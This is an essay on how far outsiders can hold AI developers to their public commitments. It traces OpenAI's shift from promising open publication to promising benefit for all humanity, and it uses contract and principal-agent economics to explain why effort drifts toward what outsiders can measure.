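# Accountability When an AI Developer's Commitments Become Hard to Verify

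## What it takes to hold a developer to a promise

Companies that build advanced AI systems make many public promises about what they will and will not do, such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft, sharing research and spreading the benefits. Each of these promises is a commitment, whether or not it is legally binding. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of the world's AI policy relies on voluntary commitments. Outsiders can check some commitments in an afternoon but could not check others even with years of work. Over its history, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has moved from promising open publication toward promising benefit for all.

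Some promises are easier to hold a developer to than others. Two invented examples show the extremes. One developer announces, "We will publish this model's weights by 1 March." (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.) Another announces, "We will make sure AI benefits everyone." We can compare the two promises by asking five questions.

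| Question | "We will publish this model's weights by 1 March" | "We will make sure AI benefits everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as breaking it? | No working file is available on 1 March | Unstated |
| What evidence would show that? | The download page and a trial run of the file | A measure of how billions of people fared, and how they would have fared otherwise |
| Who can see the evidence? | Anyone with an internet connection | Nobody has all of it |
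| Who judges? | Anyone who tries the download | Nobody in particular, so in practice the company |
| What follows from a breach? | Embarrassment, unless a contract or a law adds a penalty | Very little, because nobody can establish the breach |

Even the promise about weights has gaps. "Publish" could mean making them available to everyone or only to approved researchers, and a developer might release a cut-down version of the model. One more sentence would close those gaps. The promise about benefit would need far more detail. The developer would have to specify whether it covers a person who loses a job to AI and gets a cheaper doctor, when the benefit must arrive, and what it will be compared with. Clear wording is also not enough on its own, since a company can publicly miss the 1 March deadline and face no consequences, as the bottom row of the table shows.

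Scholars of government have long broken accountability into parts in a similar way. Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, reduces talk about accountability to six linked questions. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in this definition because without it the actor is only providing information. For the same reason, transparency is not enough for accountability. A developer that posts a long document on its website and takes no questions has been transparent, but no particular forum has examined what it did.

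Bovens was writing about European public bodies, which usually answer to a parliament, a court or an audit office. An AI developer faces a looser collection of people. Members of the public see products, publications and press coverage, and can do little beyond complaining or taking their business elsewhere. If the developer began as a charity, its donors gave money for a stated purpose and may hold letters that record it. Customers have contracts and can test the product, but not the process behind it. Regulators can demand documents only where a statute gives them the power. Rivals have the expertise to spot an implausible claim, and may either publicise it or drop the same promise themselves. Staff are outsiders only in the sense that they do not make the decisions. They see the most, but confidentiality terms or fear for their jobs may keep them quiet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,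 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds investors and insurers, who also need to know whether a company's promised safeguards exist.

These groups can work in sequence. Bovens notes that an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Similarly, an employee might tip off a journalist, whose story prompts a regulator to open a case.

### Observable, verifiable and enforceable

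A commitment is observable when outsiders can see whether the developer kept it. It is verifiable when someone can prove compliance or breach to a third party, such as a court, regulator or auditor, who can then act on the proof. It is enforceable when someone has the standing (a recognised right to complain) and the power to penalise a breach.

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of a Nobel lecture, gives the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant. If a court could verify the mine's costs, the contract could tie the price to them. If only the two companies can observe the costs, a court couldn't apply such a clause. In this literature, the observers are the parties to the contract. A promise to the whole world has a much larger audience,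 most of whom have little access to the facts. The developer's staff fall somewhere between the parties to a contract and this wider audience.

Suppose a developer promises that its safety team can delay any launch. An engineer is in the meeting when the team asks for another week and an executive makes clear that nobody should ask again. The team withdraws its request. The engineer has seen the developer break its promise, but the minutes record a unanimous decision to launch, and a court would have only the engineer's memory as evidence against them.

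A developer's lapse can also be obvious and still go unpunished. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and how it responds to the risks it finds. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Anyone can confirm this by looking for the policies, but the commitments were voluntary, and Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures carry no penalties.

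Even complete proof that a company neglected a commitment may not give the people harmed a legal claim, as the law on public benefit corporations shows. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. If emails proved that the directors never considered that purpose, the people it was meant to help still could not sue under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, because directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty, or, in a listed company, holders of $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its purpose to shareholders at least every two years. The statute does not require it to publish the report, though its charter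 may.

A developer's promise can also be enforceable but hard to verify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state's Attorney General enforces this with a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The Attorney General will have to work from press reports, tips from whistleblowers and suspicion. That may be enough for a promise about public documents, since anyone can supply the evidence, but enforcing a promise about what happens inside the company depends on someone disclosing it.

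### Three ways a promise becomes hard to check

A promise has an unclear standard when its wording does not settle what would count as breaking it. One of the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 included a general promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company could claim to have done this by giving ten people a veto over launches, or by hiring two hundred people with no veto. Wang and colleagues found that the text contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to write their own before they could score any company. They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that it had been completed.

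A promise can be vague without any intent to deceive. Hart supposes that the power plant needs pure coal, but that coal has too many possible impurities for anyone to define purity in advance. Ten years later, ash proves to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. A developer writing a policy for models it has not yet built has the same difficulty. OpenAI's safety framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, describes in some detail the capabilities that put a model in its "High" category. It then rules out deployment until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Outsiders can test a model against the category description, but OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently."

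Hidden conduct is a different problem, because the promise is clear but only people inside the company know whether it was kept. The White House commitments also covered the protection of unreleased model weights, with limits on which staff could access them and a programme to detect insider threats. The evidence consists of access lists and security logs, and publishing those could help someone steal the weights. For most of the sixteen signatories, Wang and colleagues found no public documents showing that the company had kept this commitment. They note that a company may satisfy a commitment without publishing anything about it, so a lack of documents doesn't prove a breach.

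Developers publish a good deal about their models, usually in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can fulfil that duty. The developer still writes the card, however, and may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Brundage and colleagues argue that such public information seldom reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to inspect the missing details in private and publish conclusions, since many of those details are legitimately confidential.

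An outcome is untraceable when people can see it but nobody, not even an auditor, can tell how much of it the company caused. Baliga and Sjöström, in a 2009 paper on contracts, use the example of an architect and a builder who put up a building together. Its quality depends on the design, the workmanship and luck, so an outsider can judge the finished building but cannot tell how much each contributed.

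The same problem affects any promise to improve society. Another White House commitment was to support research that could help with major challenges such as early cancer detection. A company can document that support. Suppose instead that it had promised fewer deaths from cancer, and that deaths then fell. New drugs, better screening, richer hospitals and other companies' models would all have contributed. The building case is easier in one respect, because the architect and the builder know who did what. Baliga and Sjöström show that a contract can in theory get them to reveal this, with fines payable to a third party, although Hart, discussing related schemes, knew of no real contract that used one. A contract could not get a company to reveal its share of the fall in cancer deaths, because the company does not know it either.

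The remedies differ accordingly. Better wording fixes an unclear standard but not the other two problems. "Only twenty named employees can open the weights" is a clear promise, but an outsider still cannot check it. Access fixes hidden conduct, because an auditor with the logs could check that promise in a day or two. But even with every file in the building, the same auditor could not decide whether a team had enough power to count as "empowered", or how many cancer patients owed their lives to the company.

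When an outcome can't be traced to a developer's actions, one option is to measure it against a comparison group, for instance by giving a diagnostic tool to some hospitals before others and following the patients of both groups. This works for a single tool in a single field, but hardly at all for a promise that AI will benefit everyone. Another option is for the company to promise something within its control, such as a sum of money or a number of free accounts. But this is a new promise rather than a clarification of the old one, and the company could keep it in full while the people it meant to help ended up no better off. The promise that AI will benefit everyone has all three problems: it lacks a standard, the decisions that affect it are made in private, and thousands of other organisations influence the result.

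How easily outsiders can verify a promise doesn't determine whether it is worthwhile or whether the developer is keeping it. A developer may guard its weights carefully and have nothing it can safely show the public. Another may publish a model's weights on 1 March, as promised, when the model is two years out of date and nobody wants it. An outsider who gave credit only for what a company could prove would rank the second developer above the first. A company can also promise what it was going to do anyway, which is why Wang and colleagues ask for reports that make clear whether a commitment changed a company's conduct. And a developer can usually rewrite its own policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023.

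## How OpenAI's promises moved from open publication to benefit for all

OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the launch post by Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the rest of the founding team. They wrote that the lab's goal was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and that it would not need to generate a financial return. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and the lab would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions.

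OpenAI therefore promised both benefit and openness on the first day. Over the next eleven years, it kept the wording of the benefit promise nearly the same but rewrote the openness promise several times.

Outsiders could check much of the original version. Patents are public records, so anyone could look for OpenAI's and ask to use one, although OpenAI could also keep its promise to share patents by never filing any. "Strongly encouraged" is looser because it describes how managers will treat researchers, and a researcher who published nothing would not have broken it. But people could count papers and code releases, and the lab would have had trouble explaining a long period without any.

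In an interview published with the launch, Sam Altman, who co-chaired the lab with Elon Musk, went further and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, was more careful a week or two later, saying that OpenAI shared its work by default but had no obligation to share everything, and that its name was in this sense a misnomer.

OpenAI gave the firmest version of the promise to the US tax authority, the IRS. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would release its results on its website and its software under open source licences. It also said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. This did not contradict the launch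 post, because an owner can license a patent to everyone for free, but it left OpenAI able to stop sharing later.

### Openness as a tactic

The founders were already discussing limits in private. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the bylaw.

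On 2 January 2016, someone whose name the archive redacts warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to a blog post that made the case. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever, then research director, replied within the hour. He argued that if AI went from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

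Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had good reason to think about recruitment. The following month, Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year, while one member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. Academic researchers value the freedom to publish, and OpenAI could offer it without spending money. A recruit who joined that winter for open science would have wanted to know that the research director expected the openness to end.

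Brockman did say something close to this in public the same month. He said OpenAI considered only its mission to benefit humanity immutable, and everything else a tactic. He thought the best tactic for the time being was to be quite open, with rare exceptions, such as an important partnership that required proprietary code. He said OpenAI would change tactics as needed and be transparent about any change, unless transparency seemed unsafe.

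In March 2016 a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, when some technology could be too dangerous to share immediately. In every case, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". The fact checker could have tested a plain "yes" by comparing OpenAI's website with what its researchers said they were working on, but there was no comparable way to test the claim about benefits.

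### The early mission page and the 2018 Charter

When OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, it described its publishing policy in new terms on its mission page: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It expected to eventually create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns.

This made the promise depend on motive. Outsiders could check the launch post's promise by asking whether OpenAI had published something, but to check the mission page's promise they also had to ask why it hadn't. OpenAI kept its word if it withheld a model's weights to stop spammers, but broke it if it did so to stay ahead of Google. In both cases, the public sees only that the weights are unavailable. OpenAI can also have both motives at once, since withholding the weights keeps them from spammers and competitors alike. This kind of hidden conduct is hard to audit,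 because even an auditor with every email might find both reasons in the same thread.

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

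In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". It expected safety and security concerns to reduce this publishing in future and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Anyone who read the Charter in 2018 had notice that OpenAI would publish less. But OpenAI set no minimum, so it could publish one safety paper a year and still say that it had done what it expected to do. The Charter also omits the mission page's pledge not to keep information private for private benefit.

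Brockman and Sutskever explained the mission at more length in *The OpenAI Mission*, when OpenAI announced a new legal structure that would let it raise more capital. They imagined computerised doctors, cheap and accessible to everyone, that pool more clinical experience than any human could. One of the risks they listed was an economy that grows without improving people's lives, so they had some idea of what would not count as benefit. But they did not propose a way to measure benefit, or say how much of humanity could miss out before the mission had failed.

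### When OpenAI would stop competing

In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

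Few promises would demand more of a technology company, and this one includes a number, but it is still very hard to check. The number is a forecast, and forecasters disagree about AGI by decades. OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count, and it said only that the condition "might be" typical. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, or let someone else decide, and it is hardly a neutral judge of its competitors. The rival must be close to AGI "before we do", so nothing triggers the clause while OpenAI believes it is in the lead. The clause also does not require OpenAI to announce its estimates. If OpenAI keeps competing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the promise, decided that no rival qualifies, or never considered the question.

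The clause does make the mission clearer. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure, argues that the clause separates building AGI from ensuring that someone builds it safely for everyone's benefit. The mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete at all. An employee could raise that argument in a meeting, even if nobody could bring it to court.

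### The mission in the tax filings

American charities must describe their mission or main activities in their annual tax return. The IRS can use this description to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and compared them line by line.

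In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It deleted the sentence about community and sharing in 2018, the year of the Charter. In 2020 "humanity as a whole" became "humanity". In 2021 OpenAI stopped writing of helping the world to build safe AI and gave itself the job of developing and deploying it. It added the word "safely" in 2022. The answer for 2024 is a single sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." (The missing apostrophe is OpenAI's.)

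Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the texts reprinted in the article support Willison's account that the word was added in 2022. Earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology". The article reprints six versions of the mission, which makes five changes, not the six in its title.

Most comment on the 2024 version concerned safety. Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability at Tufts University, who thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI replied that it had changed its words and approach to serve the same goal. The 2024 wording matches the mission in the Charter from six years earlier, and OpenAI still describes safety as part of its work elsewhere. Its agreement with the California Attorney General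 (2025) also gives directors separate duties on safety.

The loss of the phrase "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" received less attention but matters more for checking whether OpenAI keeps its promise of benefit. Economists can measure evenness, at least roughly. If AI made a few thousand people immensely rich and everyone else slightly better off, it would benefit all of humanity, but the benefits would not be evenly distributed.

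### The principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In it, Altman restates the mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The aim is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Altman does not promise to publish research.

Most of the principles would be hard to break. Under the principle of universal prosperity, Altman wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", and says that OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power and its data centres around the world follow from a belief in that future. A company that cared only about its own prosperity might well do the same. Altman also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, so it can explain a failure on one principle as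 a success on another.

The principle of adaptability, though, contains a promise that outsiders can check. Altman writes that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Brockman made almost the same promise in 2016, but with an exception, absent from Altman's version, for cases where transparency seemed unsafe. Anyone who saves dated copies of OpenAI's principles can compare them and look for an explanation of each difference.

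OpenAI's Charter is still on its website, and in a 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, the company undertook to publish it as the principles for carrying out its mission. Yet when OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that the five new principles guide its work. Altman's statement does not mention the Charter or explain how the two lists fit together. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that the new list omitted the pledge to step aside for a safer project and concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That conclusion is too strong while the Charter remains posted. In the nearest passage of his statement, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. If the new principles replaced the pledge,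 OpenAI did not explain when, how or why in the document that promised such explanations.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The April principles contain no such limit. This time they dated the statement and gave a reason, that humanity must keep control of its own future. That goes some way toward keeping the promise, though readers may disagree about whether the call for limits changes an operating principle or applies an old one.

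The table puts the main clauses to four of the five questions that any commitment raises.

| Clause | What would break it? | What evidence would show that? | Who can see the evidence? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" (2015) | Managers discourage publication | Accounts from staff; a fall in papers is a hint | Staff, and the public for the papers | Anyone, on partial evidence |
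| Share patents with the world (2015) | OpenAI refuses someone the use of a patent | Patent registers and OpenAI's replies to requests | Anyone who asks | Anyone |
| No secrecy "for private benefit" (early mission page) | OpenAI withholds work to gain an advantage | The reasons behind each decision | The people who decided | OpenAI |
| Stop competing with a safer project and assist it (2018) | OpenAI competes on after a qualifying project comes close | Forecasts of the project's progress and a view of its values | The project and OpenAI each see part | OpenAI |
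| Ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity" (2018) | Unstated | How everyone fared, and would have fared otherwise | Nobody has all of it | In practice, OpenAI |
| Be transparent about changes of principle (2026) | OpenAI changes a principle without explaining it | Dated copies of its published principles | Anyone | Anyone |

The answer to the fifth question, what follows from a breach, is almost the same for every row: criticism, and perhaps the loss of some staff or donors. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish the Charter, so the Attorney General could take it to court for removing the Charter from its website. Not For Private Gain argues, however, that the Charter's pledge to assist a safer project does not legally bind the company, because the pledge is not in its certificate of incorporation.

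### What OpenAI published and what it held back

OpenAI's shift from open to closed publishing has been uneven. The first prominent case of withholding came in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full version, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, and it cited the Charter's warning about reduced publishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

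Outsiders could follow all of this because OpenAI said what it was withholding, gave a reason and then released the model. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from each. The episode shows that a developer can be wrong about the danger of publishing, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI feigned the worry to hide a commercial motive.

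In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's size and design in a long paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. It withheld much more in March 2023, when it published test results and a discussion of risks in its technical report on GPT-4 but declined to disclose the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important later.

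That looks like a breach of the early mission page, since protecting a lead over competitors is a private benefit. OpenAI could answer that the Charter replaced that page, and that the Charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI turns out. On this view, a commercial lead serves everyone. The argument may be sincere, but it lets OpenAI count almost any competitive secret as a contribution to the mission, so the test of motive would rule out very little.

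OpenAI then became more open again in some respects. In August 2025 it released the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2 that anyone could download and run, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced. It kept their training data private, along with the weights of its leading commercial models. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematics suits this kind of sharing because a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that found it.

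In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave internal measurements of how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. Companies normally guard such figures. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures across the industry more urgent. OpenAI was now citing safety as a reason to publish despite the competition, whereas in 2023 it had cited both safety and competition as reasons to keep quiet.

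Outsiders used the data within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A change this large in the pace of AI development matters to regulators and rivals, who could not have calculated it from OpenAI's products alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing the information despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quoted a METR employee who praised how much data OpenAI had recently been publishing.

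Outsiders can analyse these measurements but cannot repeat them, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which they do not have.

### Whether outsiders lost anything

This history can be read as OpenAI escaping accountability. In 2016 it told a government agency that sharing research was central to its mission, and anyone could see whether it was sharing. By 2024 its stated mission contained nothing that an outsider could check. OpenAI changed the wording as it came to depend on investors. Ebrahim, whom Gioino quotes, takes the changes as a signal that OpenAI puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. The texts alone can't support that conclusion, since a company may shorten its mission statement for many reasons, but the mission became harder to check whatever the motive.

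OpenAI's defenders can reply that benefit was always the goal and openness only a means, and much of the record supports them. In its launch post, OpenAI put humanity's benefit first and called for AI to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". Within weeks, Karpathy and Brockman publicly qualified the commitment to openness, and in its Charter OpenAI announced that it would publish less. When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) argued that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI and quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had known this. The quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment. The email is good evidence of what Musk knew, but it was private, so other donors, recruits and the public had only the public statements to go on.

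The defence also rests on the claim that publishing can do harm. The founders had argued the opposite at the launch. Altman said that secrecy had rarely made technology secure, and Musk thought the best protection was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate. Their argument depends largely on defence keeping up with attack. A fraudster gains little from AI if a thousand other people can use the same AI to spot fraud, but those people may not be able to stop an outbreak in time if someone uses it to make a pathogen.

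Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness spreads useful technology quickly and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but could also intensify a race to build superintelligent AI. A careful developer two years ahead of its rivals could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. If it had published everything, its lead might be only a few weeks, and any pause would let a less careful developer finish first.

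This is a serious case for keeping some scientific methods secret, which may protect the public, but it does not cover everything that OpenAI stopped promising. Bostrom favours partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. In 2018 OpenAI removed from its tax filing the wish to share its "plans and capabilities". A company can tell outsiders that it plans to build a more capable model next year, and what it will do if the model proves dangerous, without revealing how to build one, so keeping those plans secret mostly protects the company from questions.

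As evidence of benefit, OpenAI's 2024 post pointed to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people used, and to examples such as a hospital group that used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms at a sixth-grade reading level. People can check that the free version exists and ask the hospital group about its forms. But OpenAI chose the examples, and examples of people AI has helped don't show how everyone else has fared.

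The old promise also had limits, because a developer could publish all its research and still leave the world worse off. Publications could not fully show how open a lab was either, since outsiders never see a full list of what it does not publish. Suppose a lab finishes 50 pieces of research one year and 400 the next, and publishes 40 each year. The public sees no change, although the published share has fallen from 80% to 10%. When OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it published "most" of its research, only its staff knew the total. The figures of November 2026 have the same limit, because OpenAI chose which models to include and which text to test them on. The GPT-4 report lists what it leaves out, but outsiders have no such list for projects that OpenAI never announced.

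## Why effort moves toward what outsiders can measure

Outsiders can learn something about a lab's openness by counting its papers, but very little about its contribution to humanity by looking at how humanity is doing. Economists have studied such differences in how easily things can be measured since the 1970s, mostly in employment and insurance. Their work suggests that the difference affects what the lab does as well as what outsiders know.

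Economists call the basic problem hidden action. One party, the agent, does something that matters to another, the principal, who sees only a signal of it that also depends on luck. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner sees when the machine stops but can't be sure how careful the repairman was, because luck also affects the running time. On a fixed wage, the repairman earns nothing extra by taking care. If his pay depends entirely on running time, he takes more care but loses money when he is unlucky, so he will want higher average pay in return.

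Suppose the owner can also find out which part failed, and the repairman has no control over some of the parts. Holmström shows that, for the same running time, the owner should pay the repairman more when one of those parts failed. More generally, he shows that an extra signal allows a contract both parties prefer if and only if the signal carries information about the action that the existing signals lack. This holds however noisy the signal is, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use.

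Some signals fail this test. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a householder whose precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The burglary is evidence about the precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing. Similarly, if someone steals an AI model's weights, the theft is evidence about the developer's security, but the harm the thief then does adds little.

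*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists consider the principle the most robust result in their work on hidden action, although it may fail where a mathematical shortcut in the original proof is invalid. Holmström warned that an informative signal might not help if the parties limit themselves to simple kinds of contract. Still, the result is a good reason not to dismiss weak evidence about AI developers, such as a fall in publications or one employee's account. Outsiders also don't have to watch all the time. Holmström points out that a principal can save money by investigating only after a bad outcome, or at random.

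### How strongly reward should follow a signal

A noisy signal may have some value and still deserve very little weight. Holmström's lecture derives a standard formula for how much.

The agent exerts effort e. The principal sees a signal equal to e plus luck, where the luck has variance v (its average squared size). The agent receives a fixed sum plus b times the signal, so b is the strength of the reward. Pay is flat when b = 0, and the agent receives the full value of any extra work when b = 1.

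Effort e costs the agent ½·c·e², where c measures how steeply the cost rises. The next unit of effort costs c·e and earns b, so the agent stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. A larger b also makes the agent's pay depend more on luck. In the model, the agent dislikes this risk as much as losing ½·r·b²·v, where r measures risk aversion and v is the variance of the luck.

The principal has to cover the agent's costs through the fixed sum, or the agent would turn down the job. The two parties therefore do best together if they choose b to maximise the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk:

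b/c − b²/(2c) − ½·r·b²·v

A small increase in b changes this total at a rate of 1/c − b/c − r·b·v. At the best value of b the rate is zero, which gives

b = 1/(1 + r·c·v)

When r and c both equal 1, noise of 0.25 gives a reward b of 0.8, and noise of 9 gives a reward of 0.1. Since e = b/c, the agent's effort is also 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the principal ignored the noise of 9 and kept the reward at 0.8, the agent would bear risk equivalent to losing 2.88 for work worth 0.8.

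OpenAI's move from promising publication toward promising benefit resembles a move from the signal with noise of 0.25 to the one with noise of 9. The number of papers a lab publishes mostly reflects its own work, although experiments can fail for reasons beyond anyone's control and a lab can publish trivial results. Nearly all the variation in how people fare has causes outside the lab. With these illustrative noise levels, the best reward for keeping the promise falls to an eighth of its former level, and the lab's effort falls with it, even if everyone there is as honest as before. The true noise in "benefits all of humanity" may be far greater than 9.

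The newer promise could still merit as large a reward, because benefiting humanity may matter far more than publishing papers. If a unit of work is worth p instead of 1, the best reward under the formula is p times as large, so work on benefit would earn the same reward as work on publication if it were worth eight times as much. That may well be true of AI. But at the same reward, the lab would bear 36 times as much risk as it would for publication, and somebody would have to compensate it.

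Outsiders can sometimes reduce the noise by comparing agents who face the same luck. If every salesperson in a region has a bad year, the local economy is a more likely cause than laziness. This method doesn't work for a promise to benefit all of humanity, because there is no comparison group.

### When visible work crowds out hidden work

Advice about rewards has to account for the many things a lab does at once. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the example of schoolteachers. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, the teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity and writing and more on drilling the basic skills on the test. In this multitask problem, rewarding the tasks that people can measure draws effort away from the tasks they can't.

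Suppose a lab divides its effort between visible work, e₁, such as publishing safety research, and hidden work, e₂, such as checking who can open its model weights. The lab values a unit of either at m, and outsiders reward visible work with a further b per unit. The lab gains m(e₁ + e₂) + b·e₁, at a cost of ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂. When k is positive, the two kinds of work compete for the same people and computing power, so more of one makes the other more expensive.

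The lab expands each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

- Visible work: m + b = e₁ + k·e₂
- Hidden work: m = e₂ + k·e₁

If m = 0.6 and k = 0.5, a lab with no outside reward does 0.4 each of visible and hidden work. When b = 0.3, visible work rises to 0.8 and hidden work falls to 0.2. When b = 0.6, the lab does no hidden work. It values hidden work as much as before, but the people who would have done it are writing papers instead.

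The result depends on k, as the table shows for m = 0.6.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Visible work, b = 0 | Visible work, b = 0.3 | Hidden work, b = 0 | Hidden work, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| They do not affect each other (k = 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
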